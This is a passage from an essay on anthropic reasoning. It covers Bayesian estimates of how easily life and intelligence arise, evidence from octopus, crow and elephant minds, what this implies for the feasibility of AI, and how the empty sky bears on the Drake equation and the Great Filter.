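A likelihood ratio of 3.3 barely changes a firm opinion. Someone who gave the two rates even odds would end up 77 per cent confident of the faster one, and someone who began at 1 per cent would end up at 3 per cent. The likelihood is also almost flat for slow rates, changing by less than 2 per cent between an average wait of 100 billion years and an infinite one. If the average wait is long, estimates of its length therefore depend almost entirely on the prior.

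This formula treats 0.5 billion years as the exact date life began, which counts heavily against very fast rates. But life may have begun well before it left the oldest known traces. If we know only that life had begun *by* 0.5 billion years, the numerator becomes 1 − e^(−λ t_a). The evidence then favors very fast rates over very slow ones by t_now/t_a, or 9 to 1.

### The lottery calculation and its prior

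In 2002, Lineweaver and Davis published the first formal analysis, *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life Is Common...?* They compared planets to gamblers who buy a ticket every day with the same unknown chance q of winning. If a gambler from a group who all won within twelve days tells you that he won within the first three, that is some evidence that winning is easy.

Lineweaver and Davis estimated that life took at most about 600 million years to appear on Earth. Earth belongs to the group of planets where life began within two such periods, and on Earth it began in the first. From this, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that life begins on more than 13 per cent of suitable planets within about a billion years.

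Most of that confidence came from the prior, which was meant to express complete ignorance and so spread probability evenly over all values of q from 0 to 1. A 13 per cent chance over two periods corresponds to a q of about 0.068, and an even spread puts 93 per cent of the probability above that value before any evidence is considered. The early start of life raised this to 95 per cent.

Brewer (2008) pointed out in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that an even spread makes a q between 0.49 and 0.51 as plausible as one between 0 and 0.02, so a chance of one in a million gets almost no weight. He restated the prior in terms of the average wait for life and found that it makes long waits improbable before any evidence is considered. With his 200-million-year periods, it gives an average wait of over 200 billion years a probability of only one in a thousand.

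Brewer replaced it with a log-uniform prior and used the likelihood given above, with life starting at 0.25 billion years and the present at 4.3 billion. The likelihood is then about 6.3 times higher at the best-fitting rate than at very low rates. Because the likelihood never falls to zero for long waits, he could not calculate a range for the wait without assuming an upper limit. He concluded that Earth might host the only life in the universe, in which case we would have been "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so".

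### Leaving time for observers

The formula so far lets observers appear as soon as life does. In a *Comment* on Lineweaver and Davis's paper, Flambaum objected that the early start is hardly any evidence about other planets. He took it as a sign of about ten crucial steps between the simplest life and humans. Under the hard-step model, ten steps would make an early start unsurprising. They fit the timing of humans' arrival less well, since only about one in ten of the planets that complete all the steps would do so as early as Earth did.

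Lineweaver and Davis replied to this kind of objection that if life had begun a billion years later, observers would also have arrived a billion years later and found themselves on an older Earth. This works only if the planet is still habitable by then. Suppose observers always take 4.1 billion years to evolve after life begins, and the planet is habitable for 5.3 billion years. Life then has to begin in the first 1.2 billion years for observers to evolve. Even if life's origin were extremely unlikely, there would be a one-in-four chance that life on a planet with observers began in the first 0.3 billion years, so such an early start would favour a fast origin by only 4 to 1.

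Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, built this requirement into the likelihood. In their model, very fast rates have a higher likelihood than very slow ones, by a factor of roughly the time life had available to begin divided by the time within which it did begin. Both times are measured from when Earth became suitable for life.

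| Scenario | Life began within | Life had to begin within | Fast against slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 0.01 billion years | 3.0 billion years | 300 to 1 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 billion years | 3.0 billion years | 15 to 1 |
| Conservative | 0.8 billion years | 0.9 billion years | 1.1 to 1 |

They had no direct evidence for the first scenario. The last could arise if evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years to produce observers, or if only the young Earth's chemistry could produce life. In either case, life would have had to start early or not at all, so the early date provides almost no evidence.

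Spiegel and Turner then tried three priors in the optimistic scenario. Spreading the prior evenly over λ made them confident that life starts easily, while spreading it evenly over the average wait made them confident that it does not. The evidence barely changed either result. It made a noticeable difference only with the log-uniform prior, which, for rates between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years, left a 12 per cent chance that λ was below one per billion years.

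That figure depends on the prior's lower limit. Spiegel and Turner also considered a limit of 10^-22 per billion years, which corresponds to roughly one origin of life in the observable universe. A log-uniform prior with that limit puts 76 per cent of its probability on rates below 0.001 per billion years. With the dates of 0.5 and 4.5 billion years, and no allowance for the time observers need to evolve, the posterior probability of such low rates is about 75 per cent if 0.5 is an exact date and about 40 per cent if it is a deadline. An extremely rare origin therefore remains a serious possibility even in the deadline version.

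The rate at which life arises, λ, probably varies between planets. Planets with a high λ are more likely to produce observers, so Earth's rate may be well above the average.

### Kipping's odds

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, used two unknown rates, one for the origin of life and one for the later emergence of observers able to study when life began. Both events must occur within a window T of 5.304 billion years, which opened when Earth had liquid water and will close when falling carbon dioxide kills the plants.

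His main result has a simple geometrical explanation. If both events are very slow, all pairs of waiting times that fit into the window are equally likely. Plotted on a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with an area of T²/2. If life is fast and only intelligence is slow, the wait for intelligence is equally likely to take any value up to T. Comparing how well each case predicts Earth's dates gives odds in favour of fast life of:

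T / (2 × t_L)

Here t_L is the time from the start of the window to the earliest evidence of life. The odds would be T/t_L if there did not also have to be time for intelligence to evolve, so that requirement halves them. Undisputed microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago give odds of 2.8 to 1, after a small correction. Carbon in zircon crystals from 4.1 billion years ago, which may have come from living things, gives 8.7 to 1. Kipping shows that a faster rate for intelligence would only raise these odds, so he presents them as minimums. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020) quotes him as saying that common life is "always at least nine times more likely" than rare life, but this is true only if the disputed zircon carbon is counted as evidence of life.

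*The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2025) reports a newer estimate from genetics. A study that compared genes across living species estimated that the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends, lived about 4.2 billion years ago. That ancestor already had complex metabolism and lived among other microbes, so life must be older. With t_L at 0.204 billion years, Kipping's formula gives odds of 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 threshold he cites for "strong" evidence. The result is sensitive to the date, however. The odds would be about 9 to 1 if the ancestor lived 0.1 billion years later, and about 25 to 1 if it lived 0.1 billion years earlier.

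The "minimum" also depends on treating the emergence of intelligence as a single chance event. If several hard steps had to follow the origin of life, life had to leave more time for them, so an early start would be less surprising even if life were rare. With n later steps, the 2 in the formula becomes roughly n + 1. The table compares Kipping's single step with four steps.

| Earliest evidence of life | One later hard step | Four later hard steps |
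|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, 3.465 billion years ago | 2.8 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircons, 4.1 billion years ago | 8.7 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor, 4.2 billion years ago | 13 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |

So the genetic date strengthens the case for an easy origin, but it is strong evidence only if few hard steps came afterwards. Kipping describes the odds as independent of anyone's prior. This is true of the ratio itself, but you still need prior odds to turn 13 to 1 into a probability. A chemist who thought an easy origin a thousand times less likely than a very rare one would still think it about 77 times less likely after learning the new date. Kipping also limits his result to reruns of Earth's history, since conditions like those on the early Earth may be rare.

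Kipping found odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare, far weaker than the results Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from similar dates. The two calculations measure different things. Kipping compared a very slow rate with an average over all possible rates, and got a ratio between 1.4 and 1.6.

The priors differ even more. He rejected the log-uniform prior because someone has to choose its lower limit, and the answer depends on that choice. Instead he used a prior on f, the fraction of reruns in which intelligence would appear, with a density proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)). This prior favours neither high nor low fractions overall, but it gives only about a 6 per cent chance that f is below 1 per cent, and less than a one in a million chance that it is below 10^-12. An even spread would give these low values even less weight, but this prior still nearly rules out extreme rarity in advance,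 which is the fault Brewer found in the lottery calculation. The 3 to 2 figure is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is only slightly rare.

### Which facts each likelihood takes as known

Brewer divided by the probability that life had begun by now, while Kipping divided by the probability that events fit into the whole habitable window. Brewer and colleagues show that these choices are compatible. They apply FIC, under which Alice updates on both existing and being the observer selected, to a universe with N habitable planets. With Kipping's model simplified to a single rate λ, the likelihood is the product of three factors:

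[1 − e^(−NλT)] × [(1 − e^(−λ t_now)) / (1 − e^(−λT))] × [λ e^(−λ t_a) / (1 − e^(−λ t_now))]

The left-hand factor is the probability that anyone exists. The middle one covers Alice's knowledge of the present date, and the right-hand one covers when life began.

Brewer's 2008 likelihood is the right-hand factor alone. It suits someone whose prior already accounts for the existence of observers and the present date. The simplified version of Kipping's likelihood is the product of the middle and right-hand factors, and it suits someone whose prior accounts for the existence of observers but not the present date. The product of all three factors suits someone whose prior accounts for neither.

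Including the present date raises the ratio between the likelihoods of the best rate and a tiny one from t_now/(e × t_a) to T/(e × t_a). If life started at t_a = 0.5 billion years, the new ratio is about 4 to 1 for a window T of 5.5 billion years and 7.4 to 1 for one of 10 billion. The existence factor matters only for rates so low that the universe would probably contain no life. With a million planets and a window of 10 billion years, it begins to reduce the likelihood when λ falls to about one in ten million per billion years.

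To derive this result, Brewer and colleagues assume that every planet with life has the same number of observers, regardless of when life began, which they admit may be unrealistic. Planets where life starts early have more time to produce observers, so a randomly selected observer will tend to live on one even if life rarely starts. Suppose four hard steps follow the origin of life. A planet's expected number of observers is then proportional to the fourth power of the time remaining after life begins. For a window of 5.5 billion years, the ratio drops from 4 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, which removes nearly all support for the inference. Spiegel and Turner had said that relaxing their own version of this assumption would weaken the inference.

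### Whether to allow for our existence at all

Gazeau (2026), in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, says that Carter's selection argument, originally about intelligence, applies equally to the origin of life. Someone could object that life might never have begun on Earth, so the fact that it did should count as evidence like any other, and there is no reason to divide by its probability.

Without the division, the likelihood is λe^(−λ t_a), and a rate of two per billion years beats a rate of one in a million per billion years by about 740,000 to 1. The early date contributes only a factor of 3.3. The other factor, about 220,000, comes from the existence of life on Earth, so this is no longer an argument about timing.

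In the lottery analogy, whether the objection succeeds depends on how you choose the gambler. If you choose him from everyone who bought tickets, his win is evidence that winning is easy. But under SSA and FIC, Earth is like a gambler chosen from a club that admits only winners, so you can learn something only from how quickly he won.

FNC gives the objector's formula, and SIA gives the same result. The objection therefore relies on a different way of treating our existence, which has problems of its own, rather than showing an error in Carter's reasoning.

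A second origin of life would be strong evidence under either approach that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner consider a hypothetical discovery of life on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth. If both planets share the same λ and Mars had half a billion years in which life could begin, the likelihood gains a factor of 1 − e^(−0.5λ). This factor favours a rate of two per billion years over a rate of one-millionth per billion years by more than a million to one, and no selection effect cancels it. The inference would fail if meteorites had carried life between the two planets, because there would then have been only one origin.

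## Animal minds, and the difficulty of building AI

Nobody has found a second origin of life, but evolution has produced clever animals several times, some of them only distantly related to humans. These animals are evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, and so about whether engineers can build it.

Moravec compared artificial intelligence to flight in 1976. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought that intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence about AI. Chalmers made the argument more formally in 2010. He argued that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, humans can probably produce human-level AI before long.

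### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that share two premises. The first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence. The second is that, if it did, doing so is "non-hard", meaning that evolution does not need attempts on a vast number of planets to succeed once.

The argument from problem difficulty adds that problems that are non-hard for evolution are not extremely difficult for engineers, and that engineers will probably solve such problems before too long. It doesn't specify how. The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead adds that computers will soon be fast enough to run as much selection in a human timescale as our ancestors went through, so engineers could evolve intelligence on a computer.

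Both versions depend on the premise that intelligence is not hard to evolve. The selection effect casts doubt on this premise because every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

Evolution's success in producing intelligence doesn't by itself show that engineers can do the same. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution as setting an upper limit on the difficulty of building AI. Evolution tries random changes in huge populations over many generations, while engineers have theory, planning and foresight, and have achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But engineers' advantage varies from problem to problem. They have not built a machine that grows from a single cell and heals its own wounds, though evolution has done this countless times. Shulman and Bostrom also note that if we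 assume engineers can solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, we don't need the evolutionary argument.

### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom tested the argument from evolutionary algorithms by estimating how much computing it would take to repeat the relevant part of evolution in one year. They ignored evolution before nervous systems, since a computer runs on electricity and its designers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell.

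Most of the computation goes into testing each candidate, which probably means simulating its brain, so the estimate starts with the number of neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and giving each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25, and the estimate assumes a billion years of evolution. Each second of simulation takes about 1,000 operations per neuron with a very simple model, around ten billion with the most detailed models, and perhaps only one to ten with models that treat groups of neurons together.

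The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, sustained for a year. Multiplying the figures just given produces a lower end nearer 10^34, so using 10^31 favors the argument. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10^16 operations per second. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply speed by about 10^15, bringing the fastest supercomputer roughly to the bottom of the range.

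Engineers could avoid much of this work, because natural selection is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Much of evolution's work goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck on designs that are better than similar ones but not good. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before a greater ability to learn has made up for the extra energy its brain uses. Engineers could instead reward intelligence directly, using tests that gradually get harder in a simple artificial world.

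Shulman and Bostrom were unsure how much computation this would save. They guessed a factor somewhere between 10^5 and 10^25, and doubted that it would be enough. If intelligence is hard to evolve, engineers would need far more computation still, since they would have to simulate many planets to get one success.

### Why a second case escapes the selection effect

Shulman explains the selection effect by comparing intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins navigate by echoes, and we can reasonably infer from them that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve, since if it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Humans could have existed without bats, but not without intelligence. In a numerical example from Shulman and Bostrom, someone starts with even odds that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth should make them favour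 the higher figure by 100 to 1, even under SSA.

The same reasoning applies to any ability that evolved more than once, just as it would to a second origin of life on Mars. Suppose some mental ability arises at random among animals outside the human line, with an average wait of T billion years, and that they have had half a billion years to develop it. The probability of at least one independent case is:

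1 − e^(−0.5/T)

This is 63 per cent if T is half a billion years and 0.5 per cent if T is 100 billion years, so one extra case favours the shorter wait by about 127 to 1. Two extra cases favour it by about 21,000 to 1. These ratios hold under SIA as well as SSA, because nobody's existence depended on the extra cases. They are also much larger than any ratio the date of life's origin could provide. But the calculation assumes the cases are independent, and most objections to the animal evidence are reasons to doubt that.

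### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Octopuses are the example most distantly related to humans. Their last common ancestor with us lived at least 560 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools, remember, and communicate by sight.

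Their relatives the cuttlefish have something like a memory for particular events. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals and humans perceive time, describes experiments in which a cue's meaning depended on where or in what setting a cuttlefish had learned it. After a delay, the experimenters presented cues that looked identical. To choose correctly, the animal had to recall the circumstances in which it had learned each rule, since a strong association with the cue would not help. Cuttlefish do this without a hippocampus, the structure that mammals rely on for such memories.

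Octopuses also count against the theory that only animals with complicated social lives become clever, which might make intelligence rare by requiring a rare kind of society as well as a good brain. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* notes that cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, mostly live short and solitary lives. Yet they solve problems, and some octopuses even play. A flexible mind apparently doesn't require society, though human language may have required it.

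Crows and ravens belong to the corvid family, whose ancestors separated from ours about 320 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), ravens plan for the future and cockatoos break into bins that people have secured against them. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* finds that corvids and parrots have similar abilities to chimpanzees, although the birds' brains weigh at most 25 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400.

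Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. They are weaker evidence than crows or octopuses about how brains can be built, because they share the basic mammalian brain with us and their lineage split from ours only about 100 million years ago. But they show that great apes are not the only mammals to have developed such abilities.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuit?

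Crow intelligence counts as a separate evolutionary success only to the extent that it evolved after the ancestors of crows split from ours. Biologists have argued for more than half a century over how much of it did. In mammals, the neocortex, a layered sheet on the outside of the brain, handles much of perception and reasoning. Birds have no such sheet, but in the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten found that clusters of cells in bird brains were wired much like the neocortex, and he concluded that both groups had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different places in the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

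*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) traces how these circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers injected chick embryos at several ages with a chemical that marks cells as they form, then looked at where the marked cells ended up.

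The neurons formed in a different order in birds and mice. In the main bird circuit, the neurons that receive signals formed first, whereas in mice other neurons formed before them. The last neurons to form in mice joined the circuit and combined signals, but the last to form in this part of the chick brain settled outside the circuit. The two circuits also grew from different regions of the embryo. Gene activity had diverged widely between chick and mouse in the neurons that excite others, but had stayed much the same in those that inhibit others.

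Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar design. They rely on the rule that structures inherited from a common ancestor should still develop in the same way. Their earlier finding that the cerebellum, another part of the brain, is built in the same order across these groups of animals gives the rule some support. But some biologists would say two cells were inherited from the same ancestral cell type if their gene activity matched, even if they came from different parts of the embryo.

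Other work from the same year shows both separate and shared development. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) mapped the cells of the bird forebrain in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* and found, Quanta Magazine reports, that birds and mammals build similar circuits out of different cells. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, a team led by Niklas Kempynck and Nikolai Hecker compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and found close matches between the two groups in inhibitory neurons and in cells that are not neurons. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that the results favour Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains, thought they were closer to Karten's view.

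These studies make it more likely that an important circuit evolved at least twice, and so that its appearance in our ancestors was not a fluke. They do not show that reasoning evolved twice, because the circuits process sensory information and the developmental comparison covered only chickens, mice and geckos. The evidence that crows evolved intelligence separately is still mainly their behavior. Since all vertebrates inherited the same broad region of forebrain, the studies also cannot show how hard that region was to evolve.

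### Where luck could still be hidden

Shulman thinks the animal evidence leaves three possibilities under SSA. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between animals such as crows and humans. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, already have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, which every clever animal on Earth then inherited.

Eyes show how an ancestor could matter in this way. They evolved separately in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and many depend on the same controlling gene, PAX6. The ancestor of all animals with eyes already had both. The minds of octopuses and humans may likewise depend on some equally obscure feature of their common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom also say that nervous systems evolved only once, so the animal evidence doesn't show that neurons evolve easily.

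Lucky conditions that affected the whole planet would have the same effect. Earth's geology or the layout of the Solar System may be unusually good for producing clever animals. A later accident could also have helped several lineages at once. If mammals and birds developed large brains only because an asteroid removed the dinosaurs, then the intelligence of elephants and crows is not independent of ours, though that of octopuses probably still is. Luck of this kind makes intelligence rarer in the universe without making it harder to engineer, because engineers don't need to recreate those conditions to build AI.

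Animal intelligence may also be the wrong kind to develop into human intelligence. An octopus's ability to open a jar, for example, may not be a step towards being able to write a proof. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but its methods are hard to adapt to other tasks, and the brains of crows and octopuses may likewise have limits that their behaviour does not reveal. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises treating other animals' minds as lesser versions of our own, because what an animal knows depends on its body and way of life.

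The evidence is weakest for the remaining gap, between these animals and us. No other living species has human-level intelligence, although humans may have kept others from reaching it. Given the timing, at most about one hard step could have occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, but one might be enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, describes how such a step could be hard to notice. In its scenario, intelligence has an easy part, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which contains most of the complexity. At first the easy part works with a crude substitute for the hard part. Then, by extraordinary luck, the hard part appears and replaces the substitute. Most of the history would still look like ordinary gradual evolution. The post offers no evidence that this happened, but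 neither the existence of clever animals nor the dates can rule it out.

Shulman and Bostrom add another possibility that the timing of evolution wouldn't reveal. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a rare kind can ever support human-level intelligence, and whichever kind comes first prevents the others from developing. Most planets would then get stuck early with a kind that can't support it. On the few planets with the right kind, intelligence would evolve at the normal time, and the inhabitants would see nothing unusual in their history.

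### What follows under SIA and SSA

Under SIA, these doubts hardly matter. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who uses SIA should bet ten billion dollars against one cent that Hard Intelligence is false. SIA also supports the feasibility of AI more directly. If computers can run conscious simulated people, a universe with many advanced civilisations could contain enormous numbers of simulated observers with experiences like ours. SIA favours such a universe, and advanced AI would make those simulations easier to run. Anyone who accepts SIA can therefore be very confident that intelligence is non-hard, but this confidence is no better justified than SIA itself and depends very little on biological evidence.

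Under SSA, Shulman and Bostrom reach a mixed verdict, with perhaps moderate support for the premise. Extreme difficulty remains consistent with everything we observe, but many of the specific ways in which intelligence could have been hard do not. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose you start with these probabilities, and the animal evidence removes nearly all the weight from an obstacle between the first nervous systems and animals like crows:

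| Where the great difficulty lies | Before the animal evidence | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 59% |
| Before nervous systems | 20% | 24% |
| Between the first nervous systems and crows | 15% | about 0% |
| Between crows and humans | 15% | 18% |

The probability that intelligence is very hard to evolve falls only from 50 to 41 per cent, but the probability that the difficulty lies in the development of brains falls from 30 to 18 per cent. The second probability matters more for AI, because an engineer can ignore whatever made it hard for life to begin or for cells to acquire a nucleus.

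### What engineers have built since 2012

At the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 10^31 operations per second, repeating evolution in a year-long run would take about 3 × 10^38 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its model Grok 4, then the largest training run with a published estimate. Repeating evolution would therefore take about 600 billion times as many operations as training Grok 4 at the low end of the range, and about 6 × 10^24 times as many at the high end. Newer models may have used more than Grok 4, but even a training run a thousand times larger would fall short of the low end by a factor of about 600 million.

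Even with so much less computing, AI systems have become very capable. The technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When that tier was launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, on an earlier version of the problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent in March 2026. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

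Open-ended research has gone less well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Engineers trained these systems by calculating how to adjust each of a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, which is far more efficient than waiting for a useful mutation. Because nobody simulated a billion years of animal evolution to build them, the results don't vindicate the argument from evolutionary algorithms. They do support the argument from problem difficulty, or at least its claim that engineers can find shortcuts. They also weaken the worry that intelligence requires some subtle property of biological neurons, since artificial networks can solve hard mathematics problems with units much simpler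 than real neurons.

The selection effect does not weaken the evidence from laboratory success in building AI, because humans would have existed, and could have asked whether AI was possible, even if every attempt had failed. In this respect, the evidence is like the discovery of sonar in bats.

### Learning from a species that already succeeded

The new systems show much less about evolution, because they learn from human writing. That writing contains mathematics, arguments and worked solutions, all produced by the one species known to have human-level intelligence. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce such a species, AI developers started with the benefits of that luck, so their progress does not show that human-level intelligence evolves easily.

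This applies to the puzzles too. Astra could not have memorized the answers to unfamiliar problems, but it attempted them after training on an immense record of how people think.

The success of AI is still some evidence against Hard Intelligence, which Shulman and Bostrom define to include the claim that workable algorithms for intelligence are rare. If they were extremely rare, it would be a little surprising that a fairly general training method found one, even with human writing to learn from. Suppose you thought this success was 80 per cent likely if intelligence is not hard to evolve and 40 per cent likely if it is. You should then double your odds that intelligence is not hard to evolve. That is a modest change, and it should be even smaller for someone who thinks human text supplies nearly everything that matters.

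A system that reached human-level reasoning without any human data would be much stronger evidence. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go only by playing against itself, but those games have exact rules and a clear winner. If simulated creatures in a rich environment developed language and science, it would be hard to argue that evolution needed extraordinary luck to do the same.

Anthropic reasoning therefore no longer gives us reason to doubt that AI can have abilities that existing systems already have, such as writing working programs or solving difficult mathematics problems. It never gave much reason to doubt that AI could see, navigate or handle objects, because animals evolved these abilities in several separate lineages. If robots remain clumsier than crows, the cause is probably ordinary engineering difficulty or a lack of suitable data, not that dexterity requires a lucky accident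 that happened only once in evolution.

The fact that humans evolved is still weak evidence that engineers will find it easy to build abilities that only humans have, that machines have not yet shown, and that human writing may not fully convey. Judging which research questions are worth asking, and whether an answer is any good, may be an example. But even if evolution was very lucky to produce human brains, engineers could study and copy them without repeating the search that produced them.

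## The empty sky and the number of civilisations

Humans could have existed and built telescopes whether or not other civilisations had left visible traces in space, so what astronomers see beyond the Solar System can be evidence about other civilisations in a way that the existence of life on Earth cannot. In 1950, at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligence around each one would produce many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, call this apparent lifelessness the Fermi observation.

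Some searches for other civilisations cover very little space. Astronomers could detect radio leakage like ours only within about 18 parsecs (59 light-years). Other searches cover much more, including a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using over 85 per cent of the starlight. The absence of visitors may be stronger evidence, because most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

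### The Great Filter

Life on Earth has spread into every habitat it could use, and a few individuals are enough to colonise a new one. Hanson argued from this that if a civilisation survives and can travel between stars, some of its members will eventually do so, even if most prefer to stay home. Within a million years or so, they could be spreading at close to the speed of light and visibly altering the stars and planets they reached. Yet astronomers can explain what they see without supposing that anyone has altered it. Hanson concluded that none of the billion trillion stars in our past had given rise to such an expansion. He used the term "Great Filter" for whatever combination of obstacles stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilisation.

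His list of steps runs from a suitable star system through the first reproducing molecules, cells, sex and tool-using animals to our present stage, and finally the expansion. The empty sky limits only the product of the probabilities of these steps. If intelligence arises on a fraction p of planets, and a fraction q of civilisations go on to expand visibly, the Fermi observation suggests that pq is tiny. Either a tiny p or a tiny q would explain it equally well, but they have very different implications for humanity's future.

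For q to explain the silence through how civilisations behave, almost all of them must behave that way. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the puzzle would hardly change if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, because a galaxy that had produced a million would still have 10,000 left. Another suggestion is that aliens keep our region as a nature reserve, but Hanson replies that they would need substantial resources to keep others out.

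Silence is less puzzling if civilisations stay where they are. Spahn and Teufl (2026) model life arising and evolving on habitable planets in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, and assume that we can detect it only within a certain distance. They expect no contact if Earth's evolutionary timeline is typical. But a short detection range does not explain why no civilisation has travelled here.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

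The usual way to estimate how many civilisations there should be is the Drake equation:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

In the Drake equation, N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets with life, the fraction of those with intelligence, and the fraction of those whose civilisations we could detect. L is how many years a civilisation stays detectable.

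People usually use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues show with an invented example how this can mislead. Suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, and you know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the chance per star one in a billion. You would then expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10^-44. But if you repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of cases.

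The average over all the draws is still 100, but the median is only about nine. Much of the average comes from a minority of draws in which most of the factors are high.

The least certain factor in the real equation is fl. Sandberg and colleagues represent the rate at which life begins by a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of fifty powers of ten. No other factor ranges over more than eight powers of ten. The resulting mean for N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They find a 52 per cent probability that N is below 1, which they treat as our being alone in the galaxy, and a 38 per cent probability that it is below 10^-10, which they treat as our being alone in the observable universe.

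The 38 per cent depends heavily on the width of that curve. With the other factors at middling values, we would be alone in the observable universe if life began on fewer than about one habitable planet in 30 trillion. That rate is only about a quarter of a standard deviation below the centre of so wide a curve. If the standard deviation were five powers of ten, the probability of being alone would be about 1 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues justify the width partly by how long a protein would take to find its folded shape by random search, the example that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for hard steps. The same reply applies here, since an unknown process could narrow the search, and that would remove much of the low end of the curve.

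Sandberg and colleagues also used a method that needs no such judgement, recombining at random the individual factors from published estimates of N, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million. This gives a 30 per cent probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent probability that we are alone in the observable universe. An empty galaxy should therefore not astonish anyone, though the method relies on estimates from experts whom they consider overconfident.

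### What the silence adds

None of these figures yet takes the Fermi observation into account. Its effect depends on which part of it you use:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around any of 1,000 stars sampled | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
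| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The row on starlight assumes a 50 per cent chance that such a feat is possible and a 1 per cent chance that any given civilisation achieves it. All the rows assume that we would recognise what we were looking for. If there is a 50 per cent chance that settlers would have escaped our notice, the 85 per cent falls to about 53 per cent.

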